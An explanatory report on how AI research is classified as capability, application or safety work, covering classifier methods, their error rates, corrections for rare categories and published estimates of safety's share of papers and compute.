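# Classifying AI research by its contribution to general frontier capabilities

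## What does it mean to classify AI research by its contribution to frontier capabilities?

Classifying AI research by its contribution to frontier capabilities means sorting it by how much it improves the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Governments, research funders and AI companies want to know how much of the field's effort makes those systems generally more powerful, how much applies existing AI to a particular job, and how much reduces the harm that AI might do. Analysts usually answer this by sorting papers, patents or hours of computing time. The sorting is difficult because one piece of work can reasonably fit all three categories.

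Learning from human preferences is the standard example. People rate or compare a language model's answers, and developers then use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the model towards the kind of answer that people rated higher. A well-known paper on the method is *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022). Its title alone would place it under safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, cite it as safety work that raises capabilities. They argue that this line of work trains on preferences over a broad suite of tasks, such as summarization, question answering and code generation, and that "users prefer smarter models", so teaching a model to please its users can amount to making it more intelligent. They also note that search, advertising, recommendation and translation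 systems learn from human feedback. A paper that used nearly the same technique to improve a shop's product search would be classified as an application. Researchers still dispute where preference learning belongs, partly because they disagree about what the labels mean.

### The classes

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The date matters because a technique that improved the best models of 2020 may not improve those of 2026. General capabilities are abilities that help a model across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and knowledge, as opposed to skill at one task. Hendrycks and Mazeika define them loosely, in terms of accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. They specify "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, which states that no learning method beats the others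 when performance is averaged over every mathematically definable task. "General" therefore has to mean general over the tasks people care about.

Capability research is work that makes frontier models generally more capable, whatever its authors intended. Application research uses or adapts AI for a particular field or task, such as reading chest X-rays, without improving general capabilities much. Safety research is work meant to reduce harm from AI systems, but each study defines its scope differently. Some include fairness and privacy, while others include only the dangers of very advanced systems.

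These definitions identify capability research by its results and safety research by its purpose, so a paper can satisfy both. Some papers satisfy none of the definitions, but a scheme that classifies every paper must still assign them a class. An example is a proof about an algorithm that no frontier company uses, which is neither safety work nor an application and does not improve any frontier model.

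### Topic, intent and effect

A label can describe a piece of research's topic, its authors' intent or its effect. Asking which of these a label describes clears up much of the confusion.

Classifying papers by topic takes relatively little work. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, covers every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to assign each paper, based on its title and abstract, to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. This procedure doesn't measure whether a paper improved any model. A paper on forecasting crop yields would presumably be classified as "general capabilities", because the scheme has no class for applications.

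Intent is harder to observe, so people infer it from signs such as a stated motivation, an employer or a funder thanked in the acknowledgments. In the LessWrong analysis, 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable full text had a verified tie to a safety organization or funder on a list that the analysts had drawn up. Treating those ties as evidence of intent would give a field less than a sixth the size of the one defined by topic. The ties are a poor proxy, though, because many researchers at ordinary universities also want to reduce harm from AI, and the analysts themselves treat the count as a lower bound.

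A paper's effect is what it changed, compared with what would have happened without it. Hendrycks and Mazeika show why this can differ from what the paper's topic suggests. A researcher might improve a model's score on a safety test without improving its general capabilities, or by making the whole model more capable. In the second case, the work has what they call a capability externality, a rise in general capabilities as a side effect of safety work. Their example is anomaly detection, which means getting a model to notice inputs unlike anything it was trained on. Ordinary image classifiers tend to get better at detection as they become more accurate, so a paper could report a safety gain that the next, more accurate classifier would have delivered anyway. Hendrycks and Mazeika also show that researchers can improve detection without raising accuracy much. An abstract alone might not be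 enough to tell these two kinds of paper apart.

Some capability research also improves safety, so it counts as safety research too if judged by its effects. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of a modern model's training, makes models more accurate, and Hendrycks and Mazeika point to evidence that it also helps with robustness and monitoring, which are safety goals.

Most measurements classify research by topic because titles and abstracts are public from the day of publication. Effects on capabilities can take years to appear, if they appear at all, and estimating them requires guessing what would have happened without the work. But most decisions depend on those effects. A foundation might fund a preference-learning project because it is labeled as safety research, and unintentionally pay for a more capable chatbot.

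Some attempts define the labels by effect, mostly for computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count any compute with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities compute, even if the work also helps safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, go further and say that the boundaries are too fuzzy for any classification to track precisely which activities end up improving capabilities. The choice of rule can still change how particular work is classified. Preference learning would probably fall under alignment training, a safety subdomain with 457 papers in the conference analysis. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the same experiments would count as capabilities work if they improved the model's capabilities at all.

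### Papers, patents and compute

Each measure that analysts use covers a different part of research. Paper counts include only work that somebody chose to publish, and they give every paper the same weight, whether it changed how every company trains its models or nobody ever read it. Conference counts also miss much safety work, because a lot of it appears as preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts. Patent counts include only inventions that an owner thought worth the cost of legal protection, so they overrepresent companies and things someone might sell or copy.

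Compute, the processing power that experiments and training runs consume, is an input, so it shows where a company put its resources but is a poor measure of what the research produced. It has the advantage of being physical, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the AI company Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. But different kinds of research need very different amounts of it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training does, so a small share of compute need not mean a small effort.

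### A share of what?

People who quote shares tend to leave out the denominator. The LessWrong analysis found 2,328 safety papers among 55,794 over eight years, or 4.2%. The share was 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, with NeurIPS still to come. So "about 4%" and "about 8%" are both correct figures from the same dataset, but they cover different periods. From 2019 to 2026, the yearly number of safety papers grew 111-fold, from 9 to 999. Their share grew only about 25-fold because the conferences more than quadrupled in size.

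The safety share of AI research also depends on which papers are counted as AI research. From 2020 to 2025, the analysis counted 1,320 safety papers among the 41,114 at the three conferences, or 3.2%. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how different research communities cover AI's risks, uses a wider pool of 69,290 papers from ten venues over the same years, adding language-processing and ethics conferences. The same 1,320 papers are 1.9% of that pool. The pool's real safety share must be higher, because the added venues also publish safety papers, which this calculation leaves out. The 1,320 papers would be a much smaller fraction of all the AI papers in the world.

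Widening the numerator changes the share at least as much. The *AI safety* page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists 11,829 English-language safety articles with an American author for 2019 to 2024, which it puts at 21% of the world total. That implies roughly 56,000 safety articles worldwide. In the same six years, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers on all subjects, of which the LessWrong analysis labelled 585 as safety. The two safety counts differ by a factor of nearly a hundred, partly because ETO covers far more than three conferences and partly, no doubt, because it defines "safety" more broadly. Dividing one source's safety count by another source's total can therefore give a meaningless result, in this case a safety share of about 180%.

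The same problem applies to compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, is a rare disclosure of how a company allocates its compute. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate excludes compute for running safety classifiers and for work that served both safety and capabilities, as IT之家 notes.

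How much that last point matters depends on the company. Dean and Larsen give an invented disclosure in which capabilities research takes 64% of a company's compute, other research takes 4%, and customers, misuse monitoring and idle chips account for the rest. The company could honestly report that non-capabilities research takes 4% of its total compute or 5.9% of its research compute. It could also add misuse monitoring, which takes another 4%, and report that protective and non-capabilities work takes 8% of the total.

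A figure like Anthropic's 6% describes one week inside one leading developer. It leaves out everyone else's use of AI compute, a good deal of which is presumably application work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI had around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers combined probably had under half.

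### Why anyone wants the labels

The main reason to care which research speeds up which technology is differential technological development, an idea Bostrom (2002) named in *Existential risks*. He argued that the world probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because too many independent powers could develop it and no ban can be fully enforced. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but for something like a self-replicating machine that can survive in the environment, a single breach could be fatal to humanity. He thought people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and diagnostics while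 delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In that passage, Bostrom held that developments which advance offense and defense equally are neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them, in which case they help. Dual-use AI research, which advances both safety and capabilities, raises much the same issue, including the temptation for each developer to think of itself as the responsible one. Bostrom also listed superintelligence among the technologies to promote. He wrote that it had its own dangers, but that people would have to face those at some point anyway, and having it early would help against other risks. The principle does not by itself settle whether to slow capability research or speed it up. That depends on a further judgment about AI risk, on which people may disagree even if they classify all the research the same way.

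When Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues announced their 2022 paper, *Differential technology development*, they remarked that discussion of the idea had for years stayed within a fairly small community. The paper brought the idea into the academic literature on innovation policy. Its model case is climate change, where governments favored low-emission technologies over high-emission ones. It distinguishes defensive technologies, safety technologies and substitutes as candidates for support, and treats delaying or halting a risky technology as an option in some cases. The paper claims less for the idea than Bostrom did, presenting it as one way to generate policy options, which then need wider scrutiny.

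They also state that the approach requires someone who can foresee or identify a technology's impacts and someone who can change the relative timing. They find that both are sometimes possible. Classification attempts to meet the first requirement, and succeeds only if the label reflects the research's effects. Speeding up research about safety may well make safety arrive sooner relative to capabilities, but the two are not the same.

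### Who uses them

Forecasters need the labels because their models take research effort as an input. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, works with a formula in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Doubling compute while labor stays the same raises the rate of progress by about 37%. But the formula should include only compute that advances capabilities. If a third of a company's research compute had no effect on them, excluding it would lower the calculated rate by about 17%. A forecaster who only compares one year with another can ignore this as long as the fraction stays constant, because it cancels out. If the fraction changes, part of an apparent acceleration or slowdown comes from counting all research compute as if it advanced capabilities.

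Sandbrink and colleagues mainly address funders, both governments setting research priorities and philanthropists. Topic labels can help funders see which problems are neglected, meaning that few people already work on them. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise choosing problems partly on this basis, and a count of papers by topic is decent evidence of it. The LessWrong analysis, for example, found 657 conference papers on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and 9 on control. Such counts don't show whether another paper on control would reduce any risk, which depends on the paper's effect. The analysts would have liked to score papers for relevance to extinction-level risk, but they report that language models do this poorly and that human judgments sometimes contradict one another.

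The remaining users want to pace AI development, which means deliberately slowing it so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for leading developers to coordinate on a slowdown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested common limits based on measurements of the models themselves, which would not require labelling research. The main measurement would be pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but objected that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards. Other proposals would limit the compute that companies spend on capabilities, which requires labelling which research counts as capabilities work.

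People who want such a limit also tend to prefer one kind of classification error to the other. Westover and Sheffield would rather classify harmless work as "capabilities" than classify work that speeds up AI as something else. A forecaster has no reason to prefer either error, and a foundation trying to find every safety project worth funding might well prefer the opposite one.

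## How do classifiers sort AI papers, and how large are their errors?

Nobody can read every AI paper, so analysts use bibliometric classifiers, which assign publications to categories based on their text, metadata or citations. A classifier may be a list of keywords, a text model trained on labeled examples, a map of who cites whom, or a large language model following written instructions. All of these include some papers that don't belong in a category and miss some that do.

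Precision is the fraction of flagged papers that belong to the category. Recall is the fraction of papers in the category that the classifier flags. A classifier can get perfect recall by flagging everything, at the cost of terrible precision, so researchers often report a combined score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. With precision of 100% and recall of 10%, F1 is 18%, while the ordinary average is 55%. Computing any of these scores requires papers with known correct labels, and such papers are scarce.

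### Keyword queries

A keyword query flags any paper whose title or abstract contains a listed term. In 2019, staff at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the parent of ETO, wrote a list of 100 terms such as "neural network" and "machine translation". They searched, read the results and adjusted the list until they were satisfied. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2021) tested the list on arXiv, an open repository where authors upload papers and tag them by subject. Precision was .76 but recall was .43, for an F1 of .55. A keyword list can miss technical papers because their abstracts often name a specialized method without mentioning the field it belongs to.

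A keyword list also works best on papers from around the time it was written. This one scored an F1 of .61 on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily lower on papers from earlier years. An analyst who uses a recent list to measure a trend will therefore tend to overstate growth, because the list misses more of the older papers.

More effort doesn't necessarily fix this. The publisher Elsevier began with 800,000 candidate terms and cut them to 797, but the outside experts it consulted could not agree on a set that was both representative of AI and specific to it. Elsevier then built a hybrid, in which a statistical model learns how much weight each group of terms deserves. Dunham and colleagues' adaptation had precision of .74 and recall of .49, which gives an F1 of .59. (Their introduction puts it at .66, but their results table has .59.)

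Safety research is probably harder to identify by keyword than AI research as a whole, because it borrows terms that also have other meanings. *Whose Safety?* points out that "alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two images, and that "bias" can be social or statistical.

### Text models trained on labeled papers

A supervised classifier learns from examples people have already labeled. Dunham and colleagues took theirs from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags and editors review them. They counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags: artificial intelligence, machine learning, language processing, computer vision, robotics or multiagent systems. SciBERT, a language model pretrained on scientific papers, converted each title and abstract into numbers, and a classifier learned which patterns went with the tags. This definition of AI keeps up with the field because researchers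 keep tagging new papers.

On papers held back from training, the model for AI as a whole had precision of .83 and recall of .85, for an F1 of .84. F1 for single-subject models ranged from .86 for language processing down to .59 for machine learning, where the model found fewer than half of the relevant papers. Dunham and colleagues left the "artificial intelligence" tag for future work. arXiv defines that tag largely as whatever the neighboring tags don't cover, so its papers have little in common for a model to learn. The "general capabilities" class in the LessWrong analysis has the same problem.

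In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) retrained the classifier using a newer language model and many more papers. They then compared it with three alternatives: keywords, citation clusters, and a score for how closely each paper's text resembled Wikipedia's coverage of AI and machine learning.

| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | F1 on arXiv | Recall on papers from 13 leading AI conferences |
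|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 79% | 62% | 69% | 50% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia text | 80% | 64% | 71% | 44% |
| Citation clusters | 89% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Supervised text model | 89% | 87% | 88% | 81% |

The comparison somewhat favors the supervised model, since it trained on the same kind of label that the test used. But some of its "misses" at the conferences look defensible. One was a measurement study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, which counted as AI only because it appeared at a web conference on the list.

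Schoeberl and colleagues also ran all four methods on 72 million publications from every field, for which no correct labels exist. About 5 million were flagged as AI research by at least one method, but only about 595,000 by all four. The share of flagged papers with a Chinese affiliation ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, so a ranking of countries by AI output could change with the choice of classifier.

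### Clusters built from citations

Citation clustering groups papers that cite one another heavily, and the analyst then labels whole groups. Here the clusters only help to sort papers by topic, though some analysts also use them to trace which research built on which. CSET's map has more than 120,000 clusters. Schoeberl and colleagues used the 2019 text classifier on each cluster's English papers and keywords on its Chinese ones. They counted every paper in a cluster as AI if a majority were classified as AI.

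Clustering can pick up papers in other languages, or with unusual wording, that a text classifier would miss. But it still depends on that classifier, and *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) cautions that clusters don't correspond neatly to topics.

The majority rule would work poorly for a small category like safety. A cluster of 100 papers would add nothing to the safety count if 49 were about safety, but would add 100 if 51 were. Safety papers that belong to a larger technical literature, such as work on making robots fail gracefully, would probably be in the minority in most of their clusters and so not be counted.

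### The Observatory's safety classifier

arXiv has no tag for AI safety, so ETO had to produce its own labels. Under the Emerging Technology Observatory definition, safety research tries to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring, and testing in deployment. It leaves out most work on privacy, philosophical arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to solve safety problems elsewhere, such as crime prevention.

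Several of its rules are meant to exclude capability research. A paper on making AI more accurate in general does not normally count, even though accuracy is relevant to robustness, and a paper that relies on benchmark gains is less likely to count. These rules still depend on how authors present their work rather than on its effect.

ETO staff applied the definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. They drew some from AI research in general and others from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety work was more likely. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the staff's 75% of the time.

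Staff then wrote 83 simple rules for guessing whether a paper was about safety. Most looked for particular words, venues or publication dates. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) combined the rules' guesses into rough labels for a larger set of papers, including 15,000 unannotated ones, and trained a classifier on those labels. ETO's *Documentation* reports precision of 73.1%, recall of 79.8% and an F1 of 76.3%. ETO counts a paper as safety only if its separate AI classifier has also flagged it, so recall over the whole literature is probably lower.

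The classifier dates from 2023, and the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) lists no replacement in its change log, which runs to August 2025. The classifier's rules may therefore miss terms that have since become common. The collection of papers it sorts has changed more, because ETO dropped a commercial database in 2025 and lost about 7% of publications, according to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO found the loss fairly even across regions and fields.

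### Language models with a rubric

A large language model, like the one behind the LessWrong analysis, can classify papers without a training set, using a prompt that contains a definition and some rules for borderline cases. Aiken and colleagues used this method to find papers on developing large language models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each paper in a sentence, then classified the summary. On a random sample that staff had labeled, the method had a precision of .88 and a recall of 1.0, for an F1 of .93. Its recall was only .73 for papers on chip design and fabrication, so a good score on one category doesn't guarantee the same on another.

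*Whose Safety?* classified its papers in two passes. An inexpensive first pass kept any doubtful papers. The second used a prompt of about 4,100 words to assess how central safety was to each paper, and the study dropped those where safety was a side note. That cut 3,172 candidates to 2,182.

To check the labels, a model from another company repeated both passes on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first pass and 85% in the second. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was .89 for the first pass but only .46 for the second. A kappa of .46 at 85% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

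Kappa has its own problems when nearly all the labels are the same. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether points in human-written peer reviews had enough evidence behind them. They agreed on 83.9% of 353 points. Kappa was .06, barely above chance, while Gwet's AC1, an alternative that is steadier on lopsided data, was .81. *Whose Safety?* reports an AC1 of .79 for its second pass. Either statistic alone could mislead a reader.

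In *Whose Safety?*, one author reviewed the labels on which the two models disagreed and sided with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. In the first pass, though, the author sided with it in only 12 of 30 cases, and all 18 errors were papers that the study should have dropped. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, although both models can be wrong about the same paper.

Comparisons with human experts give mixed results, which seem to depend heavily on the method of comparison. For *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025), three researchers graded 100 topic labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They found none irrelevant, and the average grade was 1.53 out of 2, where 1 meant that a better label existed. They therefore preferred another label in nearly half of their judgments. They were also grading labels they had been shown, which tends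 to make people more lenient.

In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026), an expert sorted 191 position papers by type of claim without seeing any model's answer. The expert's label matched Gemini's 81% of the time, slightly less than the 85% agreement between models.

Results were much worse in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), where an automated judge decided whether a prediction about future research matched a real paper. Eight annotators who did not see the judge's output confirmed only 46% of its matches. An earlier check that used a different procedure gave a very different result. But the annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa of .135) and had shorter instructions than the judge, so some of the apparent error may have come from them.

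*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) used a more careful check on 220 papers from each of six disciplines. Three experts labeled each paper as AI or not without seeing the classifier's answer, and the majority label was final. None of these studies did this for safety papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives no precision or recall, but it publishes the model's reasoning for every paper so that readers can look for mistakes.

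### Why rare categories are hard to count

Even a good classifier can overstate the size of a small category. Suppose 400 of 10,000 papers, or 4%, are about safety. A classifier with 85% recall finds 340 of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,600 papers, that adds 192. It then flags 532 papers in total, or 5.3% of the 10,000, and only 64% of those flagged are about safety (its precision).

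The 2% is the false-positive rate, the fraction of papers outside the category that the classifier flags anyway. It distorts the count more when the category is smaller. If only 0.3% of papers were about safety, the same classifier would flag about 2.2% of all papers, and nearly nine in ten of those would be mistakes. If the true share then rose to 4%, a 13-fold increase, the flagged share would rise only 2.4-fold.

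An analyst who knows the error rates can correct for this. The apparent share is made up of the safety papers found and the other papers wrongly flagged:

apparent share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language models:

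true share = (apparent share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, (5.32% − 2%) / (85% − 2%) = 4%.

A false-positive rate of 2% is realistic for the broader task of finding AI papers. The scores of Schoeberl and colleagues' text model and the makeup of their test set imply almost exactly that rate. If it held across their 72 million publications, well over a million of the 2.7 million papers the model flagged would be false positives. The true number is probably lower, because medical papers, for example, are easier to rule out than the mathematics and computer science papers on arXiv.

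ETO's published scores imply a higher false-positive rate for its safety classifier. ETO reports a precision of 73% and an F1 of 76.3% for safety papers, and an average F1 of 82.5% across safety and non-safety papers. These scores are consistent only if about 31% of the test papers were about safety and the classifier wrongly flagged about 13% of the rest. If only 4% of papers were about safety, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%. That is probably too pessimistic, since ETO tested on papers chosen partly for being close to safety, and its broad definition should cover more than 4% of AI papers. Still, the 73% precision can't be assumed to hold for the whole literature.

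The language-model counts seem to have far fewer false positives, at least for older papers. The LessWrong analysis flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers from 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, its false-positive rate that year was about 0.3%. At rates that low, the flagged share is roughly recall times the true share, and if recall is constant, it cancels out when the analyst compares years.

The false-positive rate may have risen since then, because many more papers now use safety terms to discuss chatbots. In 2026 the apparent share was 8.3%. Nobody has measured recall, but if it was 85%, the true share would be about 9.5% with a false-positive rate still at 0.3%, or 7.6% if that rate had risen to 2%.

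### Limits of the correction

The correction needs accurate error rates, and measuring them takes a lot of reading. Suppose an analyst reads 100 non-safety papers and finds that the classifier flagged 2 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. In the example with an apparent share of 5.3%, a false-positive rate of 0.2% gives a corrected share of 6%, while 7% gives a negative number. Reading 1,000 papers and finding 20 errors would narrow the corrected share only to between about 2.7% and 4.9%, even if recall were known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when recall is not far above the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

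The papers the analyst reads also have to resemble the papers being counted. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, shows that correcting with known error rates removes the bias exactly, but that error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong. ETO's test papers are a convenience sample. Error rates from 2023 also might not apply to papers from 2026.

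Estimates also depend on whose labels are treated as correct. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used a model to sort Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency by purpose, and the model classified 23.3% as educational. Correcting against the study's reference labels lowered this to 19.5%. Using a single annotator's labels instead gave 12.7% for one annotator and 24.0% for another. Safety papers could easily produce a similar spread, since CSET's researchers disagreed on a quarter of the safety papers they double-checked.

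Differences between definitions can be larger still. *Whose Safety?* compared its first-pass labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had labeled many of the same papers with a language model earlier in 2026. The two studies largely agreed about ethics. But of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller labeled as safety, *Whose Safety?* put only 27% under safety, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. Roytburg and Miller had deliberately used a broader definition of safety that included robustness and verification. *Whose Safety?* suggests that readers who prefer the broader definition add its reliability class to safety, but that would raise the match to only about 58%.

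## What share of AI publications is about safety, applications or general capabilities?

Estimates of safety's share of AI publications range from about 2% to 15%, depending on which papers and years the analysts counted and how broadly they defined safety. Applications are harder to count, though medicine alone seems to account for about a tenth of AI articles. The main counts give no usable figure for general capabilities because the analysts grouped capability research with everything left over.

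The LessWrong analysis covers three leading conferences and *Whose Safety?* covers ten. Both define safety narrowly, as work on problems such as misalignment in highly capable systems.

ETO instead counts all kinds of English-language AI research and defines safety much more broadly. In 2024, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. A year later, *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023, still about 2%.

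ETO's current tables cover 2019 to 2024 and imply that about 3% of AI articles are about safety. The safety table implies roughly 56,000 safety articles, as explained earlier. In the table for AI as a whole, China's 459,932 articles are 25% of the total, so the total is about 1.84 million. The rise from 2% to 3% is partly due to rounding, since ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022, and 30,000 safety articles are 2.5% of that.

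The highest share for safety research comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, which covers only generative AI. They classified 1,178 of 9,439 papers (12%) as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

| Count | Papers counted | Definition of safety | Classifier | Safety share |
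|---|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong analysis | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | Narrow | Language model | 4.2% overall; 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 (without NeurIPS) |
| *Whose Safety?* | 69,290 at ten venues, 2020–2025 | Narrow | Language models, two passes | 3.1% overall; 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| ETO, 2024 | About 1.2 million articles, 2017–2022 | Broad | Model trained on rough labels | About 2% |
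| ETO, 2025 | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | Broad | Same | About 2% |
| ETO, current tables | About 1.84 million articles, 2019–2024 | Broad | Same | About 3% (calculated) |
| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 generative AI papers, 2020 to March 2025 | Broad, including reliability | Authors with a language model | 12.5% overall; companies 15%, universities 12% |

### Why the counts differ

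In matching years, safety made up a smaller share of papers at the three conferences than in ETO's data. From 2019 to 2022, the conferences accepted 114 safety papers out of 16,042, or 0.7%. From 2019 to 2024, their share was 1.9%, against about 3% in ETO's tables. The conferences' 8.3% and ETO's 2% cover different years, so they don't show that safety is four times as prominent at the top of the field as in the rest of it.

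ETO's share is higher for those years largely because it defines safety broadly, counting even research on training the people who use AI systems. Its 2% figure is also an average over six years, which obscures recent growth. Safety articles grew 315% from 2017 to 2022 while AI articles as a whole grew 121%, so safety's yearly share nearly doubled.

The two conference counts agree closely. Safety's share was 1.5% in both for 2023, 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because about 59% of the papers in *Whose Safety?* come from the same three conferences, both projects used DeepSeek models, and their class names are nearly identical. If the models tend to misread some kind of paper, both counts would probably contain the same error.

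Estimates of how fast safety's share has grown are less reliable than estimates of its recent level. In *Whose Safety?*, the share of papers that passed the first screen was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. The two shares were about 8% and 6.4% in 2025, but at least 2% and 0.5% in 2020. Safety's share therefore grew 13-fold by the final labels but only three- or fourfold by the first screen. *Whose Safety?* describes the label that separates these two measures as its weakest.

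Some of the growth may also come from a change in which models researchers attack. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on narrow image models as reliability research and attacks on language models as safety research. A team that switched from fooling image classifiers in 2020 to fooling chatbots in 2025 would have moved into the safety class while doing much the same kind of work. The rule is defensible, since a fooled chatbot can do more kinds of damage, but it means the trend partly reflects the field's move to language models.

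Single rules like this can change the measured safety share substantially. The same study counts interpretability as safety if it gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when the work uses a toy model. Interpretability accounts for 761 of its 2,182 safety papers, and excluding them would lower the overall safety share from 3.1% to 2.1%. In the LessWrong analysis, treating alignment training as capability research would remove 457 safety papers and lower the share from 4.2% to 3.4%.

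These disagreements are greatest at the machine-learning conferences, where most of the counted papers appear. *Whose Safety?* compared its labels with those of Roytburg and Miller and found that they matched for 96.6% of papers at FAccT, an ethics conference, but only 37.3% at NeurIPS.

### "General capabilities" as a leftover class

The fourth class in the LessWrong analysis, "general capabilities", contains every paper that fits none of the other classes. It should therefore include both theory papers and applied papers, so its share of publications doesn't measure how much research makes AI more powerful.

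*Whose Safety?* has almost the same four classes but calls the last one "General ML & Other", which is more accurate because the class covers any paper without a safety, ethics or reliability focus. Its definition mentions work on performance and efficiency, but also learning theory, scientific applications, linguistic analysis and datasets.

The 95.8% of papers outside the LessWrong analysis's safety share include ethics and reliability papers, so that figure is neither the capability share nor the size of the residual class. The first screen in *Whose Safety?* left 87.9% of papers in the reliability and general classes combined. Most published capability research is presumably in that 87.9%, mixed with theory and applications.

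At the three conferences, the number of papers outside the safety class grew from 2,692 in 2019 to 11,505 in 2025, even as the safety share rose.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives a rough idea of how much research concerns frontier-style models. It counts more than 130,000 English-language articles on large language models from 2019 to 2024, or about 7% of the 1.84 million AI articles. Research on these models grew 886% over the period, so its share of recent papers must be higher. Many of these articles presumably just use a chatbot for tasks such as grading essays, and a paper on a better training method might help frontier models without mentioning language. The 7% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of capabilities research, but it is probably closer to that share for the whole literature than 95.8% is.

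### The application share

The best evidence on applications comes from the same ETO update. It counts nearly 200,000 English-language articles on AI and medicine from 2019 to 2024, roughly 10% of all AI research, and reports 213% growth over the period. Autonomy, which covers self-driving technology and systems of cooperating agents, accounts for about 23,000 articles, a little over 1%.

Medicine's 10% leaves out finance, farming, power grids and most of science, so the total for applications should be well above it. The medical figure may be somewhat too high, because the Emerging Technology Observatory assigns subjects generously and lets an article count toward up to three of them. For example, a general method for outlining objects in images might count as medical research because its authors tested it on brain scans. Adding up the subjects to get a total for applications would also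 count some papers more than once.

The list of companies that publish the most AI articles also suggests that applications are a large part of the literature. State Grid Corporation of China, an electric utility, published 1,834 AI articles from 2019 to 2024, more than Baidu, Meta or Nvidia, according to ETO. Probably few of the utility's articles were attempts to build a better general-purpose model.

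Conference counts would miss most of this applied research even if their classifiers had an application class. The three conferences accepted 31,566 papers in those six years, less than 2% of ETO's total. A hospital team that trains a model to read X-rays is more likely to publish in a radiology journal than at NeurIPS.

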